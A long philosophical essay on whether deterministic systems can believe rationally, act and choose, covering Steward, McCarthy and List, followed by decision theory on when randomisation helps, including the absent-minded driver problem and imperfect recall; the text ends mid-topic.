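Consider a program that accepts a proof exactly when it is valid. It knows one rule, which says that from A and "if A then B" one may infer B. It goes through the proof line by line. If a line is a premise, it passes. If not, the program searches the earlier lines for a statement A and a statement "if A then B", where B is the line it is checking. It accepts the proof if every line passes. Given the proof

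1. P (premise)
2. If P then Q (premise)
3. If Q then R (premise)
4. Q (from 1 and 2)
5. R (from 3 and 4)

it accepts. If someone changes the second line to "if Q then P", nothing earlier yields Q, so the fourth line fails and the program rejects the proof.

Dr. DeVille's machine is also deterministic, and comparing it with the checker exposes a gap in the argument about Sam. Suppose each machine judges 100 proofs, half of them valid. The checker gets all 100 right. If the verdicts of DeVille's machine were fixed independently of the proofs, it will get about 50 right on average. Sam's judgements are untrustworthy because they don't depend on whether the arguments are valid. *The Strange Case of Dr. DeVille* says that deterministic processes would "presumably" have produced the same beliefs even if those beliefs had been false. This does not follow from determinism, because the checker is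 deterministic and its verdict changes when the proof changes from valid to invalid.

A program that rejected a valid proof one time in ten, with everything else the same, would be a worse checker and would not have better reasons for its verdicts. Lockie thinks a free person determines her own thoughts, which he distinguishes from both necessity and luck, so this kind of chance is not what he is asking for. Kearns, however, does not see how a self that determined a choice could leave it open. The example still shows that reliable judgement does not require the power to judge wrongly.

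James Jordan, whose version of the old charge Boyle and colleagues examined, answered examples like this one by arguing that calculating machines are reliable because people who understood arithmetic built them to be. If prior causes determine human thinking in the same way, he said, we have no such assurance about ourselves and could not recognise our own mistakes. Boyle and colleagues reply that a determinist can explain how people came to be capable of finding the truth, for instance by saying that the capacity helped their ancestors survive. That explanation might be wrong, and the checker example does not establish that human brains are reliable, only that being determined does not make them unreliable. Someone who rejects determinism must also explain why people so often get things right, and an undetermined power to think differently does not by itself explain it.

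It is less clear whether the checker accepts a proof for a reason. Imagine a second program that contains a list of every valid proof up to five lines long, using only the letters P, Q and R, and accepts a proof if it is on the list. The two programs always agree within that range, so reliability alone doesn't distinguish them. But the first responds to the relation between the lines, which is what makes a proof valid, while the second only matches symbols against its list. If believing for a reason requires a verdict to depend on what makes it right, the first program comes closer than the second.

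Even the first program does not check its own rule. If its programmer had mistakenly entered "from B and 'if A then B', infer A", it would enforce that rule just as strictly. A person might notice the mistake, because a street can be wet without rain. The programmer could add a routine that tries every combination of true and false for A and B, and discards any rule that leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It would reject the bad rule, which fails when A is false and B is true, and keep the good one. The routine would be as deterministic as the rest of the program, but nothing in the program would check the routine itself.

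*The Strange Case of Dr. DeVille* argues that this regress rules out rational belief under determinism. Sam can check his judgements only by making more judgements, which the same process produces. But people in an undetermined world also have to check their reasoning by reasoning. Chevarie-Cossette notes that philosophers have two standard ways to stop the regress: some beliefs may need no further support, or beliefs may support one another. Neither depends on free will. Some philosophers hold that a person is responsible for her actions only if she is their ultimate source, but even if they are right, she can have good reasons without being the ultimate source of those reasons.

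A variant of the experiment on Sam separates being determined from being indifferent to truth. Suppose that DeVille replaces the machine with one that makes Sam judge a proof valid exactly when it is valid, and tells him so. Sam still cannot escape the machine. According to a note in the paper, he would be no better off, because only a free reasoner can believe rationally, but he would surely now have grounds to trust his judgements. Whether he would understand the proofs depends on how the machine works. If it simply gave him a feeling of certainty at the end, he would be like someone who relies on an infallible adviser. If it led his attention from the first two lines to the fourth and made him see that the fourth follows from them, it is hard to say what he would lack compared with someone who checks the proof unaided.

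## Whether a determined system can act and choose

When Sam checks a proof, he forms a belief about it, but he also acts. He decides to begin, moves his eyes down the page, and may stop halfway to make tea. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Helen Steward (2012) defends "agency incompatibilism", the view that there could be no actions at all in a deterministic world. If she is right, a deterministic program can return the correct verdict on every proof without ever acting to find it.

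Steward's argument that determinism threatens free will begins with action, whereas most such arguments begin with the unfairness of blaming people for what they could not avoid. Responsibility comes into her argument only because nothing can be responsible unless it can act. Her argument therefore applies equally to animals and machines that nobody would blame.

### The settling argument

Steward develops the argument at length in her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). In outline, it runs:

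1. To act is to settle some matter at the time of acting, such as whether one's arm goes up.
2. Nothing can settle a matter at a time if something earlier has already settled it.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled every matter long ago.
4. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

Suppose Anna raises her hand at noon. If determinism is true, the state of the world at eleven o'clock, or a million years earlier, already guaranteed that she would, so nothing was left for her to settle.

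In *Agency and Incompatibilism*, Clarke defines "settle" more exactly. An action at time t settles a question if the action, together with the laws of nature, guarantees one answer, and nothing before t guarantees any answer. Determinism is the claim that earlier states guarantee every answer about what comes later, so on this definition no action settles anything if determinism is true. It is harder to show that acting involves settling in this sense.

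The usual alternative is the causal theory of action, according to which a bodily movement is an action if the person's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Sam wants to know whether the proof is valid and believes that reading the fourth line will help, and these states cause his eyes to move. Determinism poses no problem for this theory, since the beliefs and desires can have causes of their own.

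One of Steward's complaints is that nobody has explained what "in the right way" means without either allowing counterexamples or implicitly assuming that the agent was in control. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Steward adds that no obvious belief or desire explains many of the things people do, such as fidgeting or wandering up and down a room.

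Her main objection is that the theory is supposed to explain action without mentioning agents, but relies on ideas that already involve them. Only some things have bodies; clocks and computers don't. She suggests that to think of something as having a body may just be to think of it as an agent that controls that body. Beliefs and desires likewise have to belong to someone who believes and wants things.

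She begins instead with how people ordinarily think about agents. She says that even three-month-old infants treat some things as starting their own movements, and that people go on to credit such things with wants, a point of view and a body of their own. In this way of thinking, no desire or decision is enough to produce an action, because the agent still has to carry it out. We easily understand how someone can firmly decide to get up and then stay in bed.

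That example supports less than Steward needs. It shows that a decision does not guarantee the action, but determinism only requires that the complete state of the world guarantees what happens. That state includes how tired the person is, how cold the room is, and everything going on in the brain. Someone could consistently believe that people often fail to act on their decisions and that every such failure has a sufficient cause.

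### Two-way powers and a bored cat

According to Steward, an agent has a two-way power to act or refrain from acting. Steward requires that every action have some description under which the agent could have refrained from it, and an animal acting on instinct can meet this requirement. A bored cat that spots a mouse in the grass may be unable to refrain from stalking it, but Steward says the cat can still take one route or another, go faster or slower, and crouch here or there. So it could have refrained from making the exact movements it made when it made them.

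The same reply applies to people who feel they have no choice. A parent whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stay outside. She can still go in through the front door or the back, and search upstairs or downstairs first.

Steward has two reasons for including animals. First, people apply the same way of thinking to a cat almost as readily as to each other, and she takes this as evidence that this way of thinking picks out a real difference in nature, unless there are good arguments to the contrary. Second, she thinks incompatibilism becomes much less plausible if humans are the only large objects that escape determinism. She holds that a cat lacks moral responsibility because it doesn't understand right and wrong, not because it is a kind of machine. She excludes vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and computers.

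Steward's position is quite different from Lockie's argument about belief. A mathematician may be unable to accept an invalid step and too absorbed to leave a proof unfinished, but by Steward's standard she still acts if she could have written the next line a moment later. The standard doesn't require that she could have got the answer wrong.

### A machine with a random-number device

If a deterministic machine lacks only openness, an engineer could add it. For example, a household robot could carry a small radioactive source and a counter. When it meets a chair leg, it goes left if the counter registers an even number of decays in the next second, and right if the number is odd. If radioactive decay is truly random, nothing before that second guarantees which way the robot will go. A pseudorandom generator would not provide this openness, because its seed would already guarantee the route.

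Steward's account of settling gives her a reason to deny that the robot is an agent. As Clarke notes, she accepts that undetermined events, such as an unstable atom's emission of a particle, can settle matters when they occur. But she requires that the agent settle the matter, and here the decays settle whether the robot goes left, while the robot only follows the result. She thinks that when a computer opens a program, events inside the computer explain everything that happens, and we do not need the computer itself as a further cause.

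But then it is hard to say what the cat has that the robot lacks, since openness alone would not make either of them an agent. If an undetermined event in one of the cat's neurons sends it to the left of a bush, we could just as well say that the neuron, rather than the cat, settled the route. To avoid this, Steward must hold that the whole cat controls its neurons, and that this control is more than some neurons affecting others.

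The robot is also indeterministic in the wrong way for Steward. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, distinguishes two ways in which determinism might be false. In the more familiar way, which she calls "pseudo-determinism", the past and the laws fix a probability for each outcome. The robot fits this description, since if its source averages three decays a second, the probability of an even number of decays in a given second is about 50.1%. Steward believes in a more radical indeterminism, in which the laws limit what agents can do but do not fix the probabilities of their actions.

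Beebee objects that Steward's arguments do not seem to support this stronger demand. If a matter stays open as long as nothing earlier guarantees an outcome, then it is still open when one outcome has a probability of 50.1%. Steward would need a separate argument to exclude the robot because its probabilities are fixed.

### Two senses of settling

Clarke accepts for the sake of discussion that agents settle matters when they act, but he thinks we can understand this in a way that is compatible with determinism. He imagines setting out to find out whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. He reads about the case, talks to knowledgeable people, and makes up his mind. In doing so, he settles at a particular time whether he believes that Oswald acted alone, because he had not made up his mind before then, though he has no effect on whether Oswald did act alone.

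If determinism is true, conditions since the beginning of the world have guaranteed every belief a person comes to hold. But those conditions did not consist in the person making up his mind. Clarke concludes that there are two kinds of settling, and that a person can still settle in one sense a matter that the past has always settled in the other.

Steward had already allowed that we sometimes use "settle" for things that earlier events determined. In a row of four dominoes, the fall of the third may settle whether the fourth falls, even though the push on the first determined it. But she replied that the third domino does not settle this *at the time* when it falls, and her argument depends on those words. The Oswald example is effective because Clarke does settle his belief at a time. If Steward insists that this too requires indeterminism, her argument would show that determinism rules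 out making up one's mind about evidence, a stronger conclusion than she draws in the book.

Clarke makes a similar point about the phrase "up to you". When a student asks whether she may arrange her courses in a certain way, and the rules neither require nor forbid it, he might tell her that it's up to her. He is unlikely to be telling her anything about the laws of nature.

Clarke presented these comments at a 2014 meeting of the American Philosophical Association. According to Clarke, Steward replied there that further argument later in her book deals with the problem. She did not say then which argument she meant, and he could not identify it.

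Her 2012 article suggests a possible answer, which is that "the agent makes no contribution" where everything about a movement is already settled. On this view, Clarke's sense of settling is too weak, because if a person's past guaranteed her decision, the decision would only happen in her. This is a claim about causes, and it needs support from a theory of how an agent can contribute something that events inside her do not.

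Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, a review of Steward's book, raises a further doubt about the appeal to our ordinary concept of an agent. He compares it with the concept of a well-adapted animal. Before Darwin, people thought animals were well adapted because somebody had designed them to be. When they learned that nobody had, they went on calling animals well adapted, and they were right to. Eagle thinks we would likewise go on calling people and animals agents if physicists discovered deterministic laws for everything in their bodies.

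Steward thinks such a discovery unlikely, because she doubts that physics dictates events such as revolutions and stock market crashes. But she says that if physicists did establish determinism beyond doubt, she would have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. This comes close to conceding Eagle's point. If she would give up indeterminism but still believe that agents exist, it is hard to see how indeterminism could be part of what it means to be an agent.

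### Whether the whole animal can control its parts

Steward's theory of what an agent contributes starts from coordination. When she types a paragraph, her fingers have to reach the right keys in the right order while she stays upright, watches the screen and thinks about what to say. Tracing each of these processes back through earlier events in her nerves and muscles might not explain why they all happened together. She borrows an example from Aristotle in which a man goes to a well for a drink and meets ruffians who kill him. We may be able to explain fully why he was there and why the ruffians were there without explaining why they were all there at the same time.

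The meeting at the well may be just bad luck. But Steward argues that the coordination of parts in a living body cannot be luck, so something at a higher level must be organising them. Cells belong to tissues, tissues to organs, and organs to larger systems, and the animal is the system at the top. It needs no soul to organise its parts, because it is made entirely of physical stuff.

Beebee does not see why this kind of control requires gaps in what the lower level determines. Steward accepts that a car can demolish a wall even though facts about the force of the impact were enough to bring the wall down. She does not think that either rules out the other as a cause. Beebee asks why we can't say the same about an agent and her neurons. The state of Anna's brain might be sufficient for her hand to go up, and it could still be true that Anna raised it.

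Steward also treats whirlpools as a case in which a whole affects its parts. Beebee imagines a whirlpool in a remote place where no animal will ever disturb it. It could be deterministic, yet it would presumably shape the movement of its water as much as any other whirlpool. Similarly, a deterministic computer operating system can make thousands of processes run in the right order, which would otherwise be an enormous coincidence. If such coordination is evidence that a whole controls its parts, then there seems to be evidence of such control in some deterministic machines.

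Beebee ends by conceding that the laws of physics may hold only when nothing interferes, and that there may be no law covering everything that birds do. Her example is a bird that apparently dropped a piece of baguette into the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in 2009. Someone who already holds this view of laws can agree with Steward without giving up any of it. But those who think that the laws fix at least the probability of every event will see Steward as casting doubt on whether there are any agents, and will want a much stronger argument. Much of the disagreement is therefore about laws of nature rather than action.

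The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell has tried to give this kind of agency a biological basis. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), he and a co-author proposed in 2022 that an agent can be a cause in its own right if it has "holistic integration", meaning that its parts are so interconnected that it no longer makes sense to break the agent down into them. Ohmura and colleagues object that this does not give the whole any influence beyond that of the parts acting on one another.

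Integration also doesn't establish indeterminism, since the parts of a deterministic network can be just as densely connected. A biological case for Steward's view would have to show that some events in nervous systems are undetermined and that the organism controls what results from them. Evidence of random noise in neurons would establish only that undetermined events occur, as they already do in the robot with the radioactive source.

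### Choosing by comparing consequences

None of this shows how a deterministic system could choose. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, tried to explain it with as little machinery as possible. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the process into two parts. One part works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. The other selects the action whose consequences the system prefers and carries it out. In a slightly simplified version of his notation, with Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if the system does a in situation s, the rule for two actions is

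Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the system prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can take an action that leaves him with $2 million or one that leaves him with $1 million, and who always prefers more money. The function Result describes what would follow from each action without implying which he will take. His rule for choosing then determines which one he takes. So a deterministic process uses a theory that allows more than one future, and McCarthy thinks this explains the feeling of having a choice.

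Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's minimal sense depends on how it arrives at its action. A chess program qualifies if it lists the legal moves, scores each one and plays the best. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves also qualifies. But noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each in a table, and a program that only looked up the answer would not qualify, even though it played identically.

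By this standard, the square-root program that averages x and 2/x does not choose, because it computes only one next guess at each step. With a small change, it would choose: it could square both x + 0.01 and x − 0.01, then move to the number whose square is closer to 2. From 1.40, it would compare 1.41, whose square misses 2 by 0.0119, with 1.39, whose square misses by 0.0679, and move to 1.41. It would then alternate between 1.42 and 1.41, on either side of √2. This program compares alternatives by a standard of correctness and acts on the result, but it is worse at finding the root than the original.

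McCarthy was happy to count this as free will, though many people will think it is too simple. He disagreed with Daniel Dennett, who held that free will requires complexity, and he wanted to find the simplest possible system that had it.

McCarthy and Steward disagree about almost every example. Steward's account of action covers cows and spiders, but McCarthy suspected that a frog catching a fly simply reacts, and that even apes rarely or never compare consequences. He proposed an experiment to test whether apes do. An ape moves a lever left or right to drop a prize onto a series of six baffles, each of which can deflect it either way, and the prize ends up with the ape or with a rival. The baffles can be arranged in 64 ways. If an ape that had practised on 32 arrangements could get the prize on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was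 predicting where the prize would go. Steward could not use this experiment to decide whether the ape acts, because she thinks it acts even when it simply grabs the lever.

McCarthy (2000) had already offered an account of what a deterministic system can do but won't, which addresses the obvious objection that greedy John can't really take the $1 million. McCarthy determines what a component can bring about by cutting the connections that carry its output, sending other signals in their place, and seeing what the rest of the system does. In his example, a counter starts at 0, one component is about to add 2 to it, and another is about to add nothing. If the first component sent a 1 instead, the counter would go to 1, so that component can put the counter at 1, although it won't. The second component can't, because the counter will reach at least 2 whatever that component sends.

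What someone can do therefore depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. McCarthy thinks several of these notions of "can" are useful. A system deciding what to do has not yet worked out its output, so it has to treat anything that some output would achieve as available.

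This explains why a deterministic chooser needs the idea of alternatives. It does not show that the chooser could have sent a different signal from exactly the same state, and McCarthy does not claim this. He remarks that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices, not of whatever freedom people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

### Agency as successful prediction

Dennett starts from how an observer predicts a system's behavior. McCarthy's discussion of a chess program helps explain this approach. Superhuman Martians could predict the program's next move by calculating what its electronics will do, and someone with less computing power could run its code on another machine. A human player can do neither, but she can assume that the program wants to win and sees the threat to its queen, and so predict that it will move the queen. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance.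 In a passage List quotes, he says that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

This definition does not depend on whether the system is deterministic. If anything, randomness makes a system less likely to meet it. A chess program that picked legal moves at random would often leave its queen open to capture, and a player who assumed that it wanted to win would predict its moves badly.

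The definition counts the noughts-and-crosses table as an intentional system, if there is enough behaviour to predict, because the table plays exactly like a program that compares moves. Ohmura and colleagues object that predicting behaviour successfully is different from finding the mechanism that causes it, and that the interpretation can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. List's weaker view, that successful explanation is only evidence of agency, seems better for anyone who thinks the table and the program differ in more than their code.

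### List's three conditions

List holds that free will requires three things:

- Intentional agency: the system acts toward goals on the basis of beliefs, desires or similar states.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control with the example of a committee vote. His intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to whether he raises his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons usually fails the first condition. If one neuron had fired a little later, he would have been in a different brain state and would still have raised his arm. So even if the brain state was sufficient for the movement, List thinks the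 intention is the better candidate for its cause. This is one way to make sense of Beebee's suggestion that Anna's hand can go up because of her even when the movement has a sufficient cause in her brain.

Dennett sometimes argued that acting freely does not require alternative possibilities. His example was Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. We still regard Luther as having acted freely. List answers that Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values. List also argues that when we explain people's actions, we assume they had alternatives. For example, a political scientist who explains why people voted for a party assumes that they compared it with another party they could have chosen.

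List (2011) argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that it is not enough to say that people would have acted otherwise if they had tried. Suppose an obsession makes it impossible for someone even to try anything else. It may still be true that they would have succeeded if they had tried, but we would not say that they could have acted differently. McCarthy's definition of "can" has the same problem, since one can always cut the obsessed person's connections and feed in another signal. List therefore requires that more than one action be possible outright, and he has to show that this is compatible with determinism.

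### The argument from levels

List's solution depends on describing the world at two levels. A physical description specifies the position of every particle. A description of an agent includes beliefs, desires and ordinary surroundings, and many different physical states fit the same description. He calls a state at this coarser level an agential state.

Suppose Maria has tea and coffee in front of her and likes both. Her brain and surroundings could be in either of two physical states, a1 or a2, which differ only in some detail of her neurons. The laws are deterministic, so she always takes the tea if the state is a1 and the coffee if it is a2.

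| Physical state now | What follows | Agential state now | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b, in which she takes the tea | A | B, she takes the tea |
| a2 | c, in which she takes the coffee | A | C, she takes the coffee |

Only one future is possible from each physical state. But a1 and a2 belong to the same agential state, A = {a1, a2}, so if we describe Maria as being in A, both B and C are possible.

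List formalises this. A history h assigns a state to each time. Physical determinism means that if two possible histories agree up to some time t, they agree at every later time. A function σ assigns to each physical state the agential state that it realises, so that σ(a1) = σ(a2) = A. Applying σ at every time turns physical histories into agential ones. An action is possible for the agent at t if it occurs in some agential history that matches her actual one up to t. The physical histories a1 → b and a2 → c don't branch, because they start in different states, but they realise the agential histories A → B and A → C, which do branch because both start in A.

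Mathematics proves that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, as a hand-tossed coin is. This does not settle whether the branching gives Maria a choice.

### Ignorance and the roulette wheel

An obvious reply is that Maria is in a specific state, either a1 or a2, rather than some general state A, and if she is in a1 she will take the tea. Calling the coffee possible may seem like saying that a face-down card could be a queen, when which card it is has already been settled and the speaker just doesn't know.

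*More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) reproduces a passage in which List answers with an analogy to weather forecasting. Individual air molecules have no weather, and meteorologists leave them out because they want to explain regularities that exist only on a larger scale. He says that this "is not driven by ignorance on our part". Likewise, he thinks that our best theories of human behaviour describe people as having options, and that we should accept the possibilities those theories describe, as we would with any other science. He allows that new discoveries could change this, but they would also undermine the practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires.

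This answers part of the objection. Someone who knew the position of every particle could still observe that people in state A sometimes take tea and sometimes coffee, so this fact doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. The card is different, because there is no useful science of face-down cards in which the same card is sometimes a queen. But Maria's actual physical state still leads only to tea. *On the foundations of the problem of free will* argues that List's solution does not give the agent a satisfactory ability to do otherwise, and Steward would surely agree. List can reply that a description of particles is the wrong place to look for what a person can do. The disagreement is then about which level matters for choice, and it cannot be settled using the two-level model.

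List also needs a rule for choosing the coarse description, or almost anything will have alternatives. If we describe the proof checker only as having received a five-line proof, both acceptance and rejection are possible. Nobody would conclude that it was free to reject a valid proof. The description leaves out the proof's contents, which explain the verdict, and if we include them, only one verdict is possible.

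The same reasoning raises a problem for some of the cases that matter most to us. When Anna concludes that 783 is divisible by 9, a good explanation mentions the sum of the digits, her knowledge of the rule and her care in applying it. The more completely these reasons explain her conclusion, the less room they leave for another one, even at the level of agents. List acknowledges that psychological determinism would challenge free will in a way that physical determinism does not. His account works better for choices like Maria's, in which a person's reasons leave several options open, than for conclusions that the evidence compels.

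Branching at a higher level is necessary for free will on List's account, but it is not sufficient. A roulette wheel, for example, has alternative possibilities of the kind that Maria has. If its coarse state is that the croupier has spun it and released the ball, many exact speeds and positions fit that state, and they lead to different pockets. But the wheel fails List's other two conditions, because it has no beliefs or desires, and no intention of its own makes the difference to where the ball lands.

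The objection is more troublesome if the wheel is inside an agent. Imagine a game-playing program so complex that nobody can explain it without mentioning its goals, so List has no simpler description to fall back on. It finds that moving the rook and moving the knight are equally good and better than any other move, so it picks one using a pseudorandom number. Its goals explain why it chose one of these two moves and not a third, so it has causal control over playing a good move, but they do not explain why it moved the rook and not the knight. So the program seems to have alternatives only in the choice between the two moves, which it does not control. The same may be true of Maria if nothing she believes or wants favours the tea.

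On List's view, it doesn't matter whether that program gets its number from a pseudorandom generator or a radioactive source. A description at the level of goals and moves leaves out both the seed and the atoms, so the two moves are equally possible either way. Steward's view requires real chance, but she would not accept that a radioactive source makes the program an agent. Neither view gives an engineer trying to build an agent a reason to replace a pseudorandom generator with a physical one.

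## Whether finding correct answers calls for determinism or for randomness

An engineer may care less about whether a program is an agent than about whether its answers are right. One mathematical part of that question is whether a program that makes some choices at random can be right more often, on average, than a deterministic one.

### Why an average cannot beat the best

Suppose a program has narrowed a question down to three answers, which have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being correct. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. It might seem more faithful to the evidence to give each answer as often as that answer is likely to be correct. But a program that does this gives the first answer only 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, and the other two answers add little:

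0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

A similar calculation applies to any random rule, because a rule that makes random choices amounts to a lottery over deterministic rules. Suppose the lottery picks rule i with probability rᵢ, and that rule i has an expected score of Vᵢ. The random rule's expected score is then

r₁V₁ + r₂V₂ + … + rₙVₙ.

The probabilities add up to 1, so this is an average of the V's, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The random rule equals the best deterministic rule only if every rule it might pick is tied for best.

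Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation. It assumes that the program has probabilities for the possible states of the world, can work out which rule is best, and can follow any rule in the lottery. It also assumes that the state of the world does not depend on how the program chooses. Randomness helps only when one of these assumptions fails.

### Decisions in sequence

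The Markov decision process is the standard model for problems that take several steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The process is fully observed if the agent always knows which state it is in.

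If there are finitely many states and actions, and each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by some γ below 1, then some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To see why, let V(s) be the most that any policy can expect to earn from s onward. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

A random choice in state s would earn an average of the values in the brackets, so the agent loses nothing by always taking an action with the highest value.

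Suppose that the program with three candidate answers earns 1 point for a correct answer and can pay 0.1 points to check the first one before it commits itself. If it answers without checking, it expects 0.6 points. If it checks, it has a 0.6 chance of confirming the first answer. Otherwise it gives the second answer, whose chance of being correct has risen to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Checking is therefore worth

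−0.1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8.

(The example leaves out γ because the process ends after two steps.) The best policy always checks, and a program that tossed a coin to decide whether to check would have an expected value of only 0.7. Chance determines the check's result, but the best response to each result is fixed.

An agent that sees only part of the state has no strict reason to randomise either, as long as it never forgets anything, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. It can base its choice on everything it has seen and done so far.

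### Opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices, scoring −1 a round if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, does better, but an opponent who knows these proportions can hold the player to an average of −0.25 by always playing paper. Only a player who chooses all three equally often, and unpredictably, can be sure of averaging 0 against anyone.

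The averaging proof does not apply to rock-paper-scissors because the relevant state of the world is the opponent's move, which depends on the player's rule. Game theorists call a rule that chooses moves at random a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose uniformly at random.

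The original argument still applies against an opponent who does not adapt. If someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, then always playing paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round, while uniform play still earns 0. Icard describes a 1992 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which people played games of this sort for money. Most players produced sequences random enough to pass fairly strict statistical tests, although people usually do badly when they just try to write down random sequences. A few players did as well or better with simple deterministic strategies, and some of these may have correctly spotted a pattern in the other player's moves.

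Pseudorandom numbers are as good as real chance against an opponent who cannot work out the seed. An opponent who could read the program's entire memory could predict every move, so the program would need numbers from a source that this opponent could not predict, such as radioactive decay. Even in a deterministic world, the source could be electrical noise too complicated for the opponent to calculate. The program would need real chance only against an opponent like Laplace's imagined intelligence, who knew the complete state of the world.

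### A driver who cannot remember

Randomness can also help when there is no opponent. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

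He therefore has only two fixed plans. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. But suppose that at each exit he continues with probability p, using a fresh random draw each time. His expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

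The best rule would be to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but he cannot follow it because he does not know which exit he has reached. If he draws independently at each exit, he takes the second exit with probability 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, and those nights account for most of his expected payoff. Tossing a coin in the bar does not help, because it selects one of his two fixed plans for the whole journey. The averaging proof therefore applies, and he can expect no more than 1.

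A pseudorandom generator would not help the driver. If it starts from the same seed at each exit, as it must if nothing in the car keeps a record, it gives the same number both times, so he does the same thing at both. If it draws a new seed in the bar and reuses it at both exits, the result is another lottery over the two plans. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that a random choice among whole plans implicitly assumes memory, because the player has to coordinate actions at different decisions.

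The generator can help only if it keeps its state between the exits, which makes it a memory. For example, a toy generator multiplies its last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. A number below 8 means "continue" and any other number means "exit". If the driver sets the generator to 1 in the bar, it gives 1 at the first exit and 8 at the second, so he always takes the second exit and gets home.

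| How the driver decides | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 |
| Always continue | 1 |
| Toss a coin in the bar to choose between those plans | 0.5 |
| Toss a fresh coin at each exit | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3, drawn afresh at each exit | 1.33 |
| Use a generator that restarts from the same seed at each exit | 0 or 1 |
| Use a generator that keeps its state, set to 1 in the bar | 4 |

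Real chance therefore has an advantage over pseudorandom numbers here, but only because the driver has no memory, and a single bit of memory would help him far more. The advantage also does not require an indeterministic world. A coin tossed at each exit would work just as well if the laws of nature determined how it landed, as long as the two tosses were unrelated. The driver needs an outside input that varies between the exits and that he has not stored.

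Piccione and Rubinstein, following a result John Isbell published in 1957, prove that fresh random draws can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may return to what seems to be the same decision without knowing it has been there before. They call this absentmindedness. Ordinary forgetting does not create a need for random draws.

They also thought the example was a paradox. A driver who plans to continue and then reaches an exit may reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now then seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from his plan, although he has learned nothing new. But a driver who leaves whenever he reasons this way would have left at the first exit, so he could not be at the second. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent.

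### Limited memory in machines and pigeons

Computers usually have reliable memory, but designers sometimes have reasons to limit what a program remembers. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone testing an AI agent in a simulation may need to keep it from remembering earlier tests, so that it can't tell whether it is in the simulation or the real world. Privacy law may also require a system to delete what it has learned about people.

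Copies of one program can face the driver's problem too. In the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, a company runs a recommendation program on many phones that can't communicate during the day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all the users see the same content and the company learns little about what else they might like. Choosing content at random solves this problem. Pseudorandom numbers seeded with each phone's serial number would also work, but then the copies would no longer be indistinguishable, and a deterministic rule could assign different content to different serial numbers.

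In an example from Icard, a coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.9, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A machine watches the tosses and has to guess which coin it is, but it has only two internal states, one for each guess. The best deterministic machine starts by guessing 0.99 and switches permanently to 0.9 when it first sees tails. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses and 57% after 200. After 500 it does hardly better than chance, because even the 0.99 coin has almost certainly landed tails by then.

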